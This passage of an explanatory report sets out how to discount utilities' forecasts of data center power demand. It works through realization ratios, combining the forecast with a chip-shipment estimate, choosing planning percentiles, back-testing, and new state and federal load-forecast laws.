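| Public statement | 3,000 MW | 5% | 60% | 90 MW | 2 years | 45 MW |
| Total | 12,500 MW | | | 2,370 MW | | 1,763 MW |

For signed contracts, the expected load is 2,000 × 0.75 × 0.60 = 900 MW. A one-year delay pushes a quarter of that past the end of 2030, leaving 675 MW. Overall, the utility should expect 19% of the listed capacity eventually and 14% by the end of 2030.

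The 60% share of power drawn lies between the 50% that Texas measured and the 70% that PJM assumes when a utility can't justify a higher figure. *Forecasting Large Loads in the Age of AI and Data Centers* (Bessasparis, Ramirez and colleagues, 2025) reports that data centers served by the California utility PG&E peak at about 67% of nameplate capacity on average. PJM's 70% may be reasonable, but state regulators couldn't work out where it came from, according to the Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission's *Electricity Load Forecast Accountability Annual Report* (2026).

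The 15% chance for requests assumes that 20% of them lead to contracts, about the same as in Ohio, and that 75% of contracts lead to a working data center. The 75% is a guess, because many of the large contracts signed during the AI boom aren't due yet.

An error in the share of power drawn affects every stage, so it doesn't average out. The eventual load would be 1,975 MW at a 50% share and 2,765 MW at 70%.

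The size of individual projects also matters. If the 2,000 MW of signed contracts is for a single campus, it will either draw 1,200 MW or not open at all, rather than draw the 900 MW in the table. If everything else goes as expected, the total will then be either 2,670 MW or 1,470 MW. A utility with a few huge projects should plan for each outcome separately.

Georgia Power uses a simulation to set its discount. Its model draws a random outcome for each project, repeats this thousands of times, and adds the median result to the utility's ordinary forecast. The simulation shows how widely results could vary, but its accuracy depends on the probabilities the utility assigns to those outcomes.

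### Illustrative example: a national forecast

People outside the utilities usually see only a total, such as the 90 GW of data center growth that US utilities forecast by 2030. Suppose a reader applies a realization ratio of 0.6, which gives 54 GW, and also has an independent estimate of 65 GW based on chip shipments.

A good way to combine the corrected utility forecast with the chip estimate is to average their logarithms, giving more weight to the more precise estimate. Growth forecasts tend to miss by a multiple, and averaging logarithms treats half and double as equally large errors. Suppose the utility forecast has a log error of 0.4, meaning the true value has about a two-thirds chance of being within a factor of 1.5 (e^0.4) of it, and the chip estimate has a log error of 0.3, or a factor of 1.35.

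Each estimate's precision is one divided by its squared error:

- utilities: 1 / 0.4² = 6.25
- chips: 1 / 0.3² = 11.11

The utilities' estimate therefore gets a weight of 6.25 / 17.36 = 0.36, and the chip estimate gets 0.64:

54^0.36 × 65^0.64 = 61 GW

The central estimate is 61 GW, a 32% discount on the published forecast. Its combined log error is 1 / √17.36 = 0.24. An 80% range extends 1.28 times that error either way, so dividing and multiplying 61 GW by e^(1.28 × 0.24) = 1.36 gives a range of about 45 to 83 GW.

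If the right ratio is 0.9, the corrected utility forecast is 81 GW, the combined estimate is 70 GW and the range is 52 to 96 GW. This raises the ratio by half but the combined estimate by only 16%, because the utilities' forecast has just over a third of the weight.

A ratio of 0.9 would make sense if utilities had already removed most of the weak projects. *Increasing the Certainty and Transparency of Load Forecasts* (Wilson, 2026) reports that utilities' forecasts are almost never the same as their full lists of requests. A ratio measured on raw requests, like the one from Texas, would therefore probably discount the 90 GW too much.

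The choice of independent estimate matters more. Replacing the 65 GW with S&P Global's later 116 GW raises the combined estimate to 88 GW, close to what the utilities published. However, the two figures may not measure the same quantity.

### When the estimates share their sources

The range of 45 to 83 GW assumes that the two estimates err independently. If both rely on the same developers' announcements, an announcement that comes to nothing will make both too high. With a correlation of *r* between the errors, the combined squared error is:

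(0.36 × 0.4)² + (0.64 × 0.3)² + 2*r* × (0.36 × 0.4) × (0.64 × 0.3)

At a correlation of 0.5, the log error rises from 0.24 to 0.29 and the range widens to about 42 to 88 GW. At a correlation of 1, the range is about 40 to 94 GW. The central estimate may also be too high, and adjusting the range will not correct that.

Chip shipments are a better check on the utilities' 90 GW than a list of scheduled projects, because the list contains many of the same sites as the utilities' figure.

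Running more simulations from the same forecasts doesn't add independent evidence. In *Determining Probabilistic Outcomes for Data Center Load Growth in the Southeast*, Manickaraj, Baek and colleagues ran 100,000 simulations and found that utilities in four southeastern states expected more growth than the vast majority of the simulations showed. But every simulation drew its growth rates from the same 15 forecasts, which came from only seven organizations. Four of the 15 were IEA scenarios, and three came from the consultancy McKinsey.

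All the simulations also started with 4.3 GW of existing data centers, but utility filings suggest 5.1 to 6.7 GW. Starting from the utilities' figures would raise every result by 19% to 56%. Manickaraj and colleagues had reasons to distrust the filings, but the range of their results doesn't include this uncertainty.

### Mistakes in discounting

Cutting every industry forecast by the same percentage would give poor results. A 40% cut to Nvidia's quarterly revenue forecasts for the year to January 2026 would have given $124 billion, when actual revenue was $216 billion. A single percentage also fails within one utility's list. In the example above, the average discount on the 12,500 MW was 81%. Applying that discount throughout the list would leave 190 MW for the sites under construction instead of the expected 540 MW, and 570 MW for the public statements instead of 90 MW.

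Two Pennsylvania utilities show the same problem. PECO, which serves Philadelphia, forecasts only projects with signed agreements and deposits, and assumes they will use 70% of the capacity they request. PJM accepted its forecast almost unchanged. PPL also counted projects whose developers had signed only a preliminary letter, and treated them as certain. PJM excluded those projects from the years before 2031, cutting PPL's 2030 forecast by more than 8,000 MW.

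PPL told investors that the projects in its forecast had contracts. The letters carry penalties for canceling, but state regulators found that PPL had only about 2,800 MW of what PJM calls firm load for 2030. Applying the same discount to PPL and PECO would cut PECO's forecast too much or PPL's too little.

A reader can also discount too much by cutting a forecast that someone has already cut. Pennsylvania's utilities expected large customers and other growth to add 15,619 MW to peak demand by 2030, and PJM reduced this to 6,123 MW. Halving PJM's figure because Texas data centers drew half of what they requested would leave about 3,060 MW. That is less than the roughly 3,800 MW the utilities expect from customers with firm contracts, a figure that already allows for customers not using all the capacity they reserve.

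The right discount also depends on whether the forecast is for a particular date or for a project's final size. Duquesne Light, the utility for Pittsburgh, told PJM that a customer without a firm contract would need 250 MW by 2030. PJM gave the project a 50% chance, assumed it would use 70% of its capacity, and spread the increase over three years:

- 2030: 46 MW, a discount of 82%
- 2031: 75 MW, a discount of 70%
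- 2032 and later: 87 MW, a discount of 65%

The 82% discount is the right one for deciding how much power to buy for 2030, and the 65% discount is right for deciding how large a substation to build, since a substation will last for decades. The customer will probably need either about 175 MW or nothing, which also matters when sizing the substation.

According to EPSA, Goldman Sachs estimates that only 50% to 60% of the data center capacity scheduled for the next one to two years will open on time. That percentage applies only to those dates, because the shortfall includes delays as well as cancellations.

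Planners should correct some overcounting by subtracting a specific amount instead of applying a percentage discount. A utility's ordinary forecast may already include some new data centers because it assumes that the local economy will grow. *Long-Term Load and DER Forecasting* (Giraldez, Mandelman and colleagues, 2025) warns that adding a list of known projects to such a forecast can count the same load twice. If the ordinary forecast already includes 300 MW of data centers, the planner should subtract 300 MW from the combined total, however likely the projects are to open.

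### One range, different plans

People who expect the same demand can sensibly plan for different amounts, because they lose different things if they are wrong. For example, three users of the range centered on 61 GW could each plan for a different amount.

A lender is financing power plants that will earn money only if the demand arrives. It loses its loan if demand is too low and gains nothing extra if demand is high. If it wants a 90% chance that demand will reach its estimate, it should use the 10th percentile, 45 GW.

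Building too much and building too little both cost money. If a gigawatt of shortage costs four times as much as a gigawatt of surplus, a grid planner should aim for the 80th percentile, 74 GW. (A real planner would use a range for one region.) Customers pay for surplus, as Bessasparis and colleagues explain, because a utility spreads its fixed costs over the power it sells. A utility with fixed costs of $2 billion a year needs 10 cents per kilowatt-hour to cover them if it sells 20 TWh, and 12.5 cents if it sells only 16 TWh.

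A government that wants to be ready in case AI progress speeds up can approve sites, plan power lines and reserve transformers now, then decide later whether to build. Suppose preparing for a gigawatt costs 5% of what a shortage of that gigawatt would cost. Preparing is then worthwhile for any gigawatt with more than a 5% chance of being needed, so the government should prepare for the 95th percentile, which is 90 GW, the same as the utilities' original forecast.

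So far the range includes no special allowance for a sudden acceleration in AI. Suppose there is a 10% chance of one, and that in this case growth by 2030 centers on 120 GW with the same log error. The three plans then change by very different amounts:

| User | Percentile | Original range | With a 10% chance of acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lender | 10th | 45 GW | 45 GW |
| Grid planner | 80th | 74 GW | 81 GW |
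| Government | 95th | 90 GW | 121 GW |

The lender can almost ignore the possibility of faster progress, but it matters more to the government than the choice of realization ratio. Adding 121 GW by 2030 would require connecting data centers to the US grid far faster than ever before. A government that takes the possibility of faster progress seriously should therefore try to speed up connections, which would help even if growth is slower.

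All three users can reduce their risk by committing in stages. A planner might buy enough capacity for the low end of the range now, then order another plant once developers start building a set amount of what they contracted for. The planner still has to order early enough for the plant to be ready in time.

### Published back-tests and shared contracts

The weakest numbers in these calculations are the chance that a project opens and the share of power it draws. Back-tests, which compare old forecasts with what happened, would give better estimates. A useful back-test would keep every project in the original forecast, along with its stage, size and due date at the time. If a utility drops canceled projects from the list, its forecasts will look more accurate than they were.

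It will take years to collect enough cases. PJM began showing the effect of data centers in its long-term forecast only in 2023, and the Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission concludes that there isn't yet enough data to judge forecasts of firm data center load. Pennsylvania's larger utilities reported only 10 large customers with binding contracts for electric service or construction. If 7 of the 10 open, the 95% range for the true opening rate would be about 40% to nearly 100%. If 140 of 200 opened, the range would narrow to about 64% to 76%. States therefore have good reason to pool their data.

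Sharing contracts would also help find duplicates. Pennsylvania's regulators found no evidence that utilities within the state had counted the same firm customer twice, but they said it would take more collaboration to rule out that these customers also had agreements with utilities in other states. Grid operators can sometimes find duplicates without seeing contracts. According to Navarro and Knoll, the operator for much of the Midwest looks for developers that submit the same building plans at several locations, and assumes each one is less likely to be built. PJM has proposed requiring utilities to ask customers about duplicate requests, and removing the requests from its forecast if the utility can't say how many duplicates there are.

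Publishing back-tests could lead utilities to forecast too low if regulators punish only forecasts that are too high. Scoring utilities' forecast ranges would be fairer. If a utility publishes 80% ranges, actual demand should fall inside about 80% of them, and it should land above the range about as often as below it.

### New laws on load forecasts

Pennsylvania's Load Forecast Accountability Act, which became law in November 2025, lets the state's utility commission examine the forecasts that utilities send to PJM, along with confidential contracts, and requires an annual report. According to the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy's *New Pennsylvania Law Aims to Protect Ratepayers from Speculative Data Center Demand*, regulators had noticed that PPL expected its demand to grow by more than 200% in nine years, while the next-highest utility expected 11%.

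In its first report, published in June 2026, the commission recommended that utilities consider sending PJM only firm load. It plans to work with them on common methods. Counting only firm load would make near-term forecasts more reliable but forecasts for the 2030s too low, because customers who will need power then have little reason to sign contracts now.

Pennsylvania extended the forecasting requirements in July 2026, according to Evergreen Action's *Pennsylvania Passes Budget, But Leaves Key Energy Affordability and Data Center Reforms* (2026). The new budget also requires data centers to report their power use to the state each year (ESG Dive). Regulators could combine those reports with the contracts to calculate how much of its reserved capacity each site uses.

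Other states have followed. A Virginia law approved in April 2026 directs regulators to investigate load forecasts (Virginia General Assembly's *Chapter 1077* (2026)). Bill trackers list similar acts as passed in Delaware (BillTrack50's *DE SB308* (2026)) and West Virginia (PRIA's *WV Load Forecast Accountability Act* (2026)). All three states are at least partly in PJM's region, so they could pool their data with Pennsylvania's.

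The federal bill is less advanced. The House passed the Load Forecasting Enhancement Act on September 15, 2026, but the Senate still has to pass it. If it doesn't do so before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce the bill.

As introduced in the U.S. House, the *Load Forecasting Enhancement Act* (2026) would have federal and state regulators study forecasting together in regional boards. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission would have a year to recommend best practices to Congress. State regulators would have two years from the bill's enactment to decide whether to adopt them.

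The bill lists forecast accuracy as a topic to study, but it doesn't require utilities to publish back-tests. Even if it became law in early January 2027, states could take until early 2029 to decide. By then, utilities will have ordered most of the equipment they need for 2030. State rules and PJM's own changes are likely to matter more than the bill for the current forecasts.
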